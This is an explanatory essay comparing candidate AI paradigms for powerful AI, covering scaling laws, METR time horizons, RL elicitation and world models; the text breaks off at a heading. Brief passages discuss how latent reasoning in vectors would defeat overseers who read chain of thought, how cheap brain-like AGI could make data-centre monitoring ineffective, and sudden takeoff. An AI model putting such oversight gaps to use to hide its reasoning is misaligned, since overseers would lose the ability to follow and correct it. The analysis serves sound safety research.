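# Which paradigms could produce powerful AI, how likely each is, and how safe

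## What is a paradigm in AI, and which ones are candidates?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, and researchers have tried very different approaches. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into a diagnostic program made of hundreds of if-then rules. The program did not learn anything itself, and it lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words. Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, by having it adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts human writing well. It learns a good deal of medicine from that writing, without its developers writing any medical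 rules.

A paradigm is a way of building AI systems, defined by what the system learns, what signal it learns from, its architecture (the design of the program that learns), and when the learning stops. Most leading AI systems of 2026 share one paradigm, in which developers train a very large network to imitate human text, train it further by rewarding good results, and then let it act through software tools.

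Some prominent scientists doubt that scaling up LLMs will be enough to produce powerful AI. Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to found a company that takes a different approach, believes it will never reach human level. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research (both are quoted in Transformer). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points instead to a decade of smooth gains from adding computing power and training tasks.

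They disagree about how to reach powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work humans do by thinking, including AI research. The term is Amodei's, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he uses it for a more capable system, one that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The broader term "general-purpose AI", in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), covers any system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including today's chatbots. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, defines "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, so a narrow system for breaking into computers might qualify. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets a higher standard than most in *Foom & Doom 1*, requiring a machine that could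 write a business plan, found the company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

Amodei defines powerful AI by what it can do and deliberately leaves open how it is built. He expects it to resemble today's LLMs, but says its architecture or training might differ, or that it might consist of several interacting models.

### How the current paradigm works

A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic. Each of its units takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, already adjusted its weights with experience; a modern network stacks such units in many layers and has hundreds of billions of weights. Nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from random values, runs an example through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss *L*.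 Calculus then gives, for every weight *w*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed, and the training program moves each weight a small step (of size η) in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Repeating this step over enormous numbers of examples is gradient descent, and gradient descent in networks of many layers is deep learning.

Almost all language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes the earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector in proportion. In "the nurse dropped the vase because she was tired", the vector for "she" can draw heavily on the vector for "nurse".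 After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token.

Pretraining compares that forecast with the token the human writer actually used. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. It is 0.69 if *p* is one half and 4.6 if *p* is one hundredth. Since people wrote the text, lowering the loss means getting better at producing what a person would have written. This is learning by imitation, although the word may suggest something too shallow, because predicting text well across the whole internet requires elaborate internal representations of what the text is about.

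Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the kind of answer that scored well more likely. The chatbots of 2022 learned from human ratings. In the newer form, RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring. Developers might sample sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem, give 1 to those whose final answer matches the known one and 0 to the rest, and adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, so it can learn methods that no human wrote down. The current paradigm began as nearly pure imitation, but improvements in ability increasingly come from training after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international report.

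A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation per token, which is too little for a hard problem. With chain of thought, the model gets around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can spread a long calculation over many tokens. The steps also form a record that a person can read.

To make an agent, developers add a harness, the ordinary computer code around the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) gives the equation "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls for (such as a web browser or a program it has just written), feeds back the results and starts the next round, without a human in between. Developers freeze the model's weights when training ends, so whatever the agent finds out while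 working is kept only as text in its input or in stored notes.

These additions have made the term "LLM" ambiguous. van Duijn and colleagues use it for any large transformer-based model that processes language, code, images or tool commands, while a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, thinks current AIs are no longer LLMs at all. So the claim that "LLMs will never do this" is unclear unless it specifies whether "LLM" means a pretrained text predictor or the whole system, including its RL and harness.

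### Five levels at which a paradigm can change

"New paradigm" can mean a change in the training signal, the architecture, the medium of reasoning, the timing of learning or the organisation. A proposal that is radical on one of these levels may leave the others unchanged.

The training signal determines what a system gets better at. Training by imitation makes it better at doing what people do, while training on reward makes it better at whatever scores well, by any means. A system can also be trained to predict things other than human behaviour, such as how a cup falls. It then learns how cups behave, but it needs something else to decide whether to drop one.

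Architecture is the level most people think of first. The textbook chapter *AGI Systems* lists newer designs such as state space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Such changes can alter how much performance improves with added compute. Byrnes points to a 2020 paper on scaling laws, in which transformers and an older design, the LSTM, follow different performance curves as they grow. He infers that we can learn nothing from today's curves about a really different learning algorithm. That seems right, but the unknown curve could be either better or worse.

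A model can reason in words or in vectors. Every transformer already computes in vectors between one token and the next. Latent reasoning would let it continue in vectors for many steps before writing anything. This is a modest engineering change, but it would greatly affect anyone who relies on reading the text to follow the model's reasoning.

Van Duijn and colleagues see a paradigm shift under way from learning only in training to learning at inference time, while someone is using the model. Continual learning would go further, because use would make lasting changes to what the system knows and can do. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about what it would take. One, following Byrnes, argued that adding RLVR cannot turn an imitation learner into a continual learner, because a continual learner has to train that way from the start. Another replied that the missing piece is an architecture.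 A third said that models do keep learning throughout RLVR, and that developers choose to freeze them before release. These blog comments don't settle the question, but they show that people variously attribute the missing ability to the training signal, the architecture or company policy.

Organisation concerns how many systems do the work. If powerful AI were a combination of models, no single model would need to be powerful. Businesses already combine models. In a talk in Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI*, Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, described firms mixing small, large, fine-tuned and open-weight models to save money. PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Microsoft and Cloudflare have released "decision models", which pick from fixed options and write no text, and that Microsoft says its own cost one two-hundredth as much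 as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in one internal test.

### How far back a successor would branch off

In May 2026 Scott Alexander suggested a way to measure how new a new paradigm would be. His essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, treats the history of LLMs as an evolutionary tree. The landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Two present-day chatbots share a very recent common ancestor. The question for any rival is how far down the trunk one must go to find the ancestor it shares with them. (Alexander also uses the gaps between the dates to estimate how soon a rival might come.)

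Latent reasoning would be a small change from today's language models. It would keep the network and most of the training but drop the written chain of thought. A language model with continual learning would be a slightly larger change, since its weights would no longer be frozen after training, if its defenders are right that the rest can stay.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, in particular as a result of an agent's own actions. World models build on deep learning but not on LLMs, and LeCun thinks the field took its wrong turn when it moved from deep learning to LLMs. The term has become popular enough that its meaning varies. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, calling it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Li stresses the structure of space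 and time, whereas LeCun stresses the consequences of actions. An agent needs to choose actions as well as predict their results. In ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, General Intuition, a company that trains on video-game recordings, gives the example of a car: the world model predicts that turning the wheel will turn the car, and an action model chooses the turn.

Learning from experience branches off at about the same level. Such an agent would start with little or no human data and learn what works through trial and error, guided by reward.

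Program search looks for a short program that solves the problem and tests candidates by running them. *Shots on Goal*, the blogger fchaubard's catalogue of hypothesised paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), groups it with neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. The psychologist Gary Marcus expects AGI to come from some such combination, with deep learning as only one part.

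Brain-like AGI, the candidate furthest down the list, is Byrnes's term for a future paradigm that uses the learning algorithms of the human brain without copying any particular brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, runs more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and he notes that nobody knows how it works. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too, because it is a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on computers. Byrnes expects a very different algorithm, so approaches that are all called "neural" may still differ greatly.

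Many specialised systems have no fixed place on the tree, because each could come from any branch. Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain and running a working copy on a computer, is not a form of machine learning. The table shows the others in their most common form, and nearly all have variants that would change a cell or two.

| Candidate | Training signal | Architecture | Medium of reasoning | Time of learning | Organisation |
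|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm, scaled up | Imitation, then reward | Transformer | Words, with vectors between them | Before use | One model in a harness, often in many copies |
| Latent reasoning | Imitation, then reward | Transformer, often with a loop | Vectors | Before use | One model |
| LLM with continual learning | Imitation and reward, then feedback from use | Transformer plus a means of lasting change | Mostly words | Throughout | One model whose copies may drift apart |
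| World models | Prediction of sights, sounds and the effects of actions | Predictor plus a part that chooses actions | Vectors | Mostly before use | One agent with several modules |
| Learning from experience | Reward | Open; deep networks so far | Open; nothing favours words | Throughout | One agent |
| Brain-like AGI | Reward and prediction | Cortex-like algorithm, still unknown | Vectors | Throughout | One agent, easy to copy |
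| Program search and neurosymbolic AI | Success on examples or formal checks | Neural network plus symbolic program | Programs and symbols | Partly afresh for each problem | One system with several parts |
| Many specialised systems | Differs by task | Any | Any; messages between systems may be words | Mostly before use | Many systems |

AI methods often merge after they separate, which living species seldom do, so a tree describes them imperfectly. The table makes this easier to see. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics of a central RL method, in a line of research separate from language modelling, and developers later combined RL with the transformer. Alexander's trunk shows only the feedback training of 2022, when the two lines merged, and leaves out the earlier RL research. A successor may well be another combination, such as a world model attached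 to an LLM, and then the question "how far back?" has no single answer. Distance on the tree also doesn't measure danger. Latent reasoning is the nearest branch, but it could make AI harder to oversee than a new architecture that still reasons in words would.

### What to compare when the question is risk

José Hernández-Orallo of Cambridge based a research project on the premise that benefits and risks take very different forms under different paradigms. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023), the grant page of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the project, describes planned work and reports no findings. Dafoe had earlier asked similar questions about kinds of AI in general: whether they would be transparent, whether they would concentrate power, and whether anyone could foresee their arrival. For the candidates in the table, five properties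 matter most.

Paradigms differ in where a system's goals come from. Amodei reports that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pretraining, and that later training is believed mostly to select among them. A system that learned from reward alone would not inherit these motivations, which could be good or bad.

Legibility is how much of a system's reasoning an overseer can follow. The overseer can read a chain of thought in English, but it shows the model's reasoning only if it reflects what the model is actually computing. When a model reasons in vectors instead, the overseer has to translate them first.

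Paradigms could differ greatly in how much compute they need, which largely determines who can build them. Only a few companies can pay for the largest LLMs. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI, once discovered, would train from scratch on roughly one consumer gaming chip. If so, tens of thousands of actors could train it, and monitoring big data centres would achieve little. He bases this estimate on his views about what the brain computes, and no working system has confirmed it.

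How suddenly a new paradigm produces powerful AI depends partly on which of its inputs are already in place. Dafoe illustrates this with a toy formula in which progress equals min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*), the smallest of the algorithm (*X*), the data (*Y*) and the compute (*Z*). If *Y* and *Z* are already at 1 but *X* is at 0, progress is 0 until somebody finds the algorithm, and then it jumps to 1. The data centres that companies are building for LLMs could be an overhang of compute for the next paradigm. Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results of his paradigm to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. A counterargument is that inputs rarely go from 0 to 1 in one step. The first version of a new method is usually weak and inefficient, and developers would probably combine it with LLMs as soon as it was useful, which would smooth out the jump. Dafoe grants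 that AI progress has tended to be gradual and piecemeal.

Another consideration is competitiveness, meaning whether a paradigm can match its rivals in ability and cost. A design with readable reasoning and well-understood goals lowers the risk only if people use it in place of something more dangerous. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, argued in his talk for Newcomer that a world of many moderately capable models is safer, because no single company or person could do outsized harm with them. His new company sells businesses the means to train and run such models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. His argument holds only if moderately capable models can compete with a single very capable one, and Alexander expects the leading laboratories to keep scaling the very capable model for as long as that is worthwhile.

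## Could today's language models be enough?

AI labs keep scaling the current paradigm because more computing power has so far brought improvements they could roughly predict. The paradigm would be "enough" if more compute, data and reinforcement learning, along with better harnesses, led to powerful AI while the network remained a transformer, the reasoning stayed mostly in words and the weights were still frozen after training. *Transformer* grants that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

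### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues found *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These values are out of date, and they depend on the text and the tokens used. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, refitted the data and got 1.82 for *E* and different values for the other constants. The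 leading laboratories don't publish their current constants.

Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the law, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 5.9 × 10²³ in total for Chinchilla. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or 1.937. With ten times the compute, it is best to enlarge both the model and the data by a factor of about √10, or 3.16. The last two terms then fall to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the loss falls to 1.865.

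| Compute | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 6.9 |
| × 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 6.5 |
| × 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 6.1 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Spending ten times as much lowers it only from 6.9 to 6.5, but the gain applies to every token. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the total loss falls by 72, so the larger model gives the actual text about 10³¹ times as much probability as the smaller one. Each further tenfold increase in spending reduces the loss by less, with a drop of 0.051 per token the second time compared with 0.072 the first.

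The law covers only loss, so nobody can tell from a loss of 1.865 whether a model can debug a program. It also covers only pretraining. The evidence for RL is rougher. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published curves showing that accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily with each multiplication of the compute used for RL, and also with each multiplication of the compute used for thinking before the answer.

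Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter. At 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years.

### Time horizons, and why they have become hard to read

The case for scaling therefore needs measurements of work. The most cited come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to carry out tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model, which one can write as:

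*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that the human times are those of someone capable but new to the project, such as a freelance contractor.

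In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later, at 320 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning is that developers could raise spending on RL very quickly while RL was a small part of the training budget, but once RL makes up a sizable fraction, that spending can grow little faster than the budget itself.

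METR's test suite then began to run out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon already ran from 170 to 729 minutes. When a model fails only a few tasks, small statistical choices matter a great deal, and in March METR (2026) lowered recent horizons by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

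Outside statisticians have since reanalyzed the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore get from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 with a much smaller gain in ability than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive and, if anything, the later part more impressive. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, would shift the horizons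 themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

METR's newest results appeared on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rates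 newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, models were clearly below it.

### An index and a mathematics test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. In the basic version, Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch then estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius.

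Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set the record at 174, up from the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues note that the new score lies above the trend for reasoning models, which was already steeper than the trend before late 2024, but add that it is one data point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the report's key evidence.

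Small differences on the index mean little. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 overall, three points below its later figure, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. In November Epoch also switched to a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty. Epoch can now estimate, for instance, that Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. But the results depend on how the analyst treats perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) shows in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. An S-shaped curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so the analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. This choice matters more as models get perfect scores on more tests.

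FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly that can happen. It is the hardest level of a test made up of research-level problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians, with answers a program can check. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, but the corrections can't plausibly account for the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

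All of this supports scaling for tasks where a program can check the answer. Evidence about ordinary work is less favorable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Do small errors add up to certain failure?

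Yann LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models cannot be reliable over long answers, because they produce one token at a time and every token carries some risk of a mistake. If the risk is ε and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through *n* tokens without one is (1 − ε)^*n*. For a model that is right 99% of the time at each step, a thousand steps give

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

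or one chance in 23,000. Making the model ten times as accurate only postpones the problem, since the chance still shrinks exponentially with length.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the model never fixes a mistake. If the model fixes nine mistakes in ten, the risk of a lasting mistake falls from 1% to 0.1% a step, and the chance of success over a thousand steps rises to 0.999^1000, or 37%. If it fixes 99 in a hundred, the chance is 90%. Pure imitation teaches this skill poorly, because published text seldom includes the mistakes its author made along the way. RL can teach it, because an attempt still earns the reward if the model makes a mistake and then fixes it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero began to stop and re-examine earlier steps after training by RL alone, without worked examples of how to do so.

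Mistakes also don't seem to be independent. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Random mistakes at a constant rate would have spread the failures over all the tasks. GPT-5 apparently lacked something that particular tasks required, and a lower error rate per token would not have supplied it.

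LeCun's argument still applies to work that gives no good signal when something has gone wrong. A coding agent can run tests to find its errors, but an agent that picks a poor research direction may not find out for months. In that kind of work, the agent is unlikely to correct the mistakes that do the most damage.

### Will the text run out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch, 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The optimal amount of training data grows with the square root of compute, so training on 20 times as much text would take about 400 times the compute.

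The old scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much running out of text would limit a model. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term *B*/*D*^β is about 0.036, so a model of unlimited size would end up only 0.036 above the lowest possible loss. This figure is unreliable because it applies the formula to some 200 times more data than Chinchilla was trained on. It does suggest that a model could become very good at predicting human text before the text ran out, but we don't know whether the last few hundredths of loss reflect something essential.

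Developers can also stretch the supply of training data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text. Models can also write new training text, but they risk learning their own mistakes if its quality isn't checked. In RL, a model can learn from thousands of its own attempts at a single problem.

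Some observers thought in 2025 that progress had already stalled. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) described OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a downgraded GPT-5 with only modest gains. It also judged that extra thinking time had brought smaller gains than earlier improvements had, and only in science, mathematics, logic and coding. Epoch's index has risen faster since late 2024 than before, so the general verdict has not held up. Brookings' narrower claim that the gains from thinking time were confined to fields where answers are easy to check has held up better.

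### Does imitation stop at what people already know?

A model that learns to write what people write seems unlikely to surpass them. If it trains on the physics of 2026, the most likely continuation of a physics paper is more of the same physics.

However, predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A researcher reports an experiment's result after observing it, but a model has to work the result out from the method described earlier in the report to predict it well. A model also combines what many people know, and it can average away their individual mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) demonstrated this with a transformer trained only on chess games by players rated up to 1000, which played at about 1500 when it was set to choose its most probable moves. The players blundered in different ways, so their most common choice in a position was better than most of their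 individual choices.

Averaging cannot produce a move that none of them would consider. Developers depend on RLVR for that. The boldest reported result is in *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter of late November 2026. He writes that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. His earlier post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called it a claimed proof. A Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption. If the proof holds, today's paradigm can go beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, at least when a person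 works alongside the model.

Steven Byrnes would not count this as an answer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he believes that no amount of RLVR or added software will take language models to superintelligence. He says he won't argue for this there, and he expects everyone to find out fairly soon. He compares language models with people, who invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design and no outside engineers to prepare each new field for them. Engineers have done a great deal of that preparation for proofs in Lean.

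### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

If RLVR only makes a model use what pretraining already gave it, pretraining still sets a ceiling on what the model can do. Researchers test whether this is the case with pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's *k* attempts is right. If the model gets a problem right with probability *p* on each attempt, pass@*k* for that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

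A hypothetical example shows why *k* matters. A pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any one attempt, and a 92% chance of solving each within 256 attempts. RL then raises the chance per attempt to 90% on one problem and lets it fall to zero on the other. The trained model solves an average of 45% of the problems on the first attempt, but at most 50% however many attempts it gets. RL has made the model far more useful but halved the range of problems it can solve.

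Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions instead did widen the range of problems it could solve.

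*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence. The researchers trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families, so findings from Qwen, which researchers in this field often use, may not apply to other models.

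Other experiments gave evidence against the elicitation view. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than usual. The trained model consistently solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the original models' advantage at high *k* disappeared on the competition problems they examined.

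The two camps may disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the pretrained model has a 10% chance of finding each one. It would find the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If RL on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model would find the whole proof 12% of the time. It would then be fair to say both that the pretrained model could already find each step and that the ability to prove the theorem is new.

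If every attempt at a problem fails, RL still has no better attempts to reinforce. Developers get around this by using easier versions of the problem or giving credit for partial success, both of which are simpler to arrange in mathematics than in running a company. These experiments also used small models and little compute by 2026 standards, so they show where RLVR succeeds and fails at that scale, but its limit at the largest scale is still unknown.

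### How often does it have to work?

A model that succeeds half the time can help someone who checks its results, but it can't replace that person. Much therefore depends on how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours has *k* = 1, which puts its 99% horizon at 16 hours divided by 99, or about ten minutes. That is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects these horizons to grow at a similar rate to the others, in which case high reliability would still come, but later.

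The sharpest criticism comes from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about real tasks inside their companies. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projecting METR's horizons from Epoch's index gives tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

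Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures are in experts' minutes, a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The figures of 33 and 41 also rest on a projection, not on measured horizons. The slow growth is harder to explain away, though it covers only four months and people tend to give better models harder and vaguer jobs. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI finds its models weaker on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and that experts disagree about how to interpret this.

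### What researchers expected, and what would change the answer

The most quoted evidence that experts doubt scaling is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. It had 475 respondents, and 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). They were judging whether scaling would succeed, not whether AGI is possible or when it might come. According to Brookings, the AAAI report's grounds for doubt include weaknesses in long-term planning, generalisation beyond the training data, memory, causal reasoning and continual learning.

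The meaning of "current AI approaches" was already changing when people answered the survey, as reasoning models trained with RLVR had been public for about half a year. A respondent who took "scaling up" to mean larger pretraining runs could now claim to have been right, because much of the progress since has come from RL, longer thinking and better harnesses. A respondent who meant the whole paradigm, and expected it to stall, has been less accurate so far. When AAAI published the survey, the best models had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about an hour. A year later, METR could no longer measure the best model properly. Planning has clearly improved, but learning on the job has not been solved, and the benchmark results don't answer that objection.

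So the 76% should count for less than it did. Few people can now argue that the paradigm fails at long chains of reasoning in mathematics or code, but it is still unclear whether progress there carries over to work that no program can score.

So another saturated mathematics test, or another puzzle that models fail, would add little evidence about whether today's language models are enough. Results on METR's evaluation-design task would be more informative. If compute grew another tenfold and models were still borderline at that task, while their scores on checkable tasks kept climbing, that would be strong evidence that the paradigm is missing something. The same would be true if the 80% horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and Google stayed below an hour for another two years, with experts' times and task difficulty held constant. A slowdown in Epoch's index while spending on training kept rising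 would be a third warning, provided it also appeared on tests that models had not nearly maxed out.

Success could be harder to interpret than failure, because developers will keep changing the paradigm. If the models of 2028 do run companies by themselves, their weights may change as they work.

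## Could world models succeed where language models fall short?

When failures take a long time to show, an agent has to foresee consequences that it can't easily test. World models are supposed to give it that foresight. Yann LeCun argues that language models can't get this foresight from text, and in July 2026 he was still calling them a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

LeCun estimates in his talks that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as the largest language models are trained on. The figure exaggerates how much there is to learn from, since one second of a child's day looks much like the next. Still, people don't have to write what a child sees, and there is far more video in the world than text.

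### Three things people call a world model

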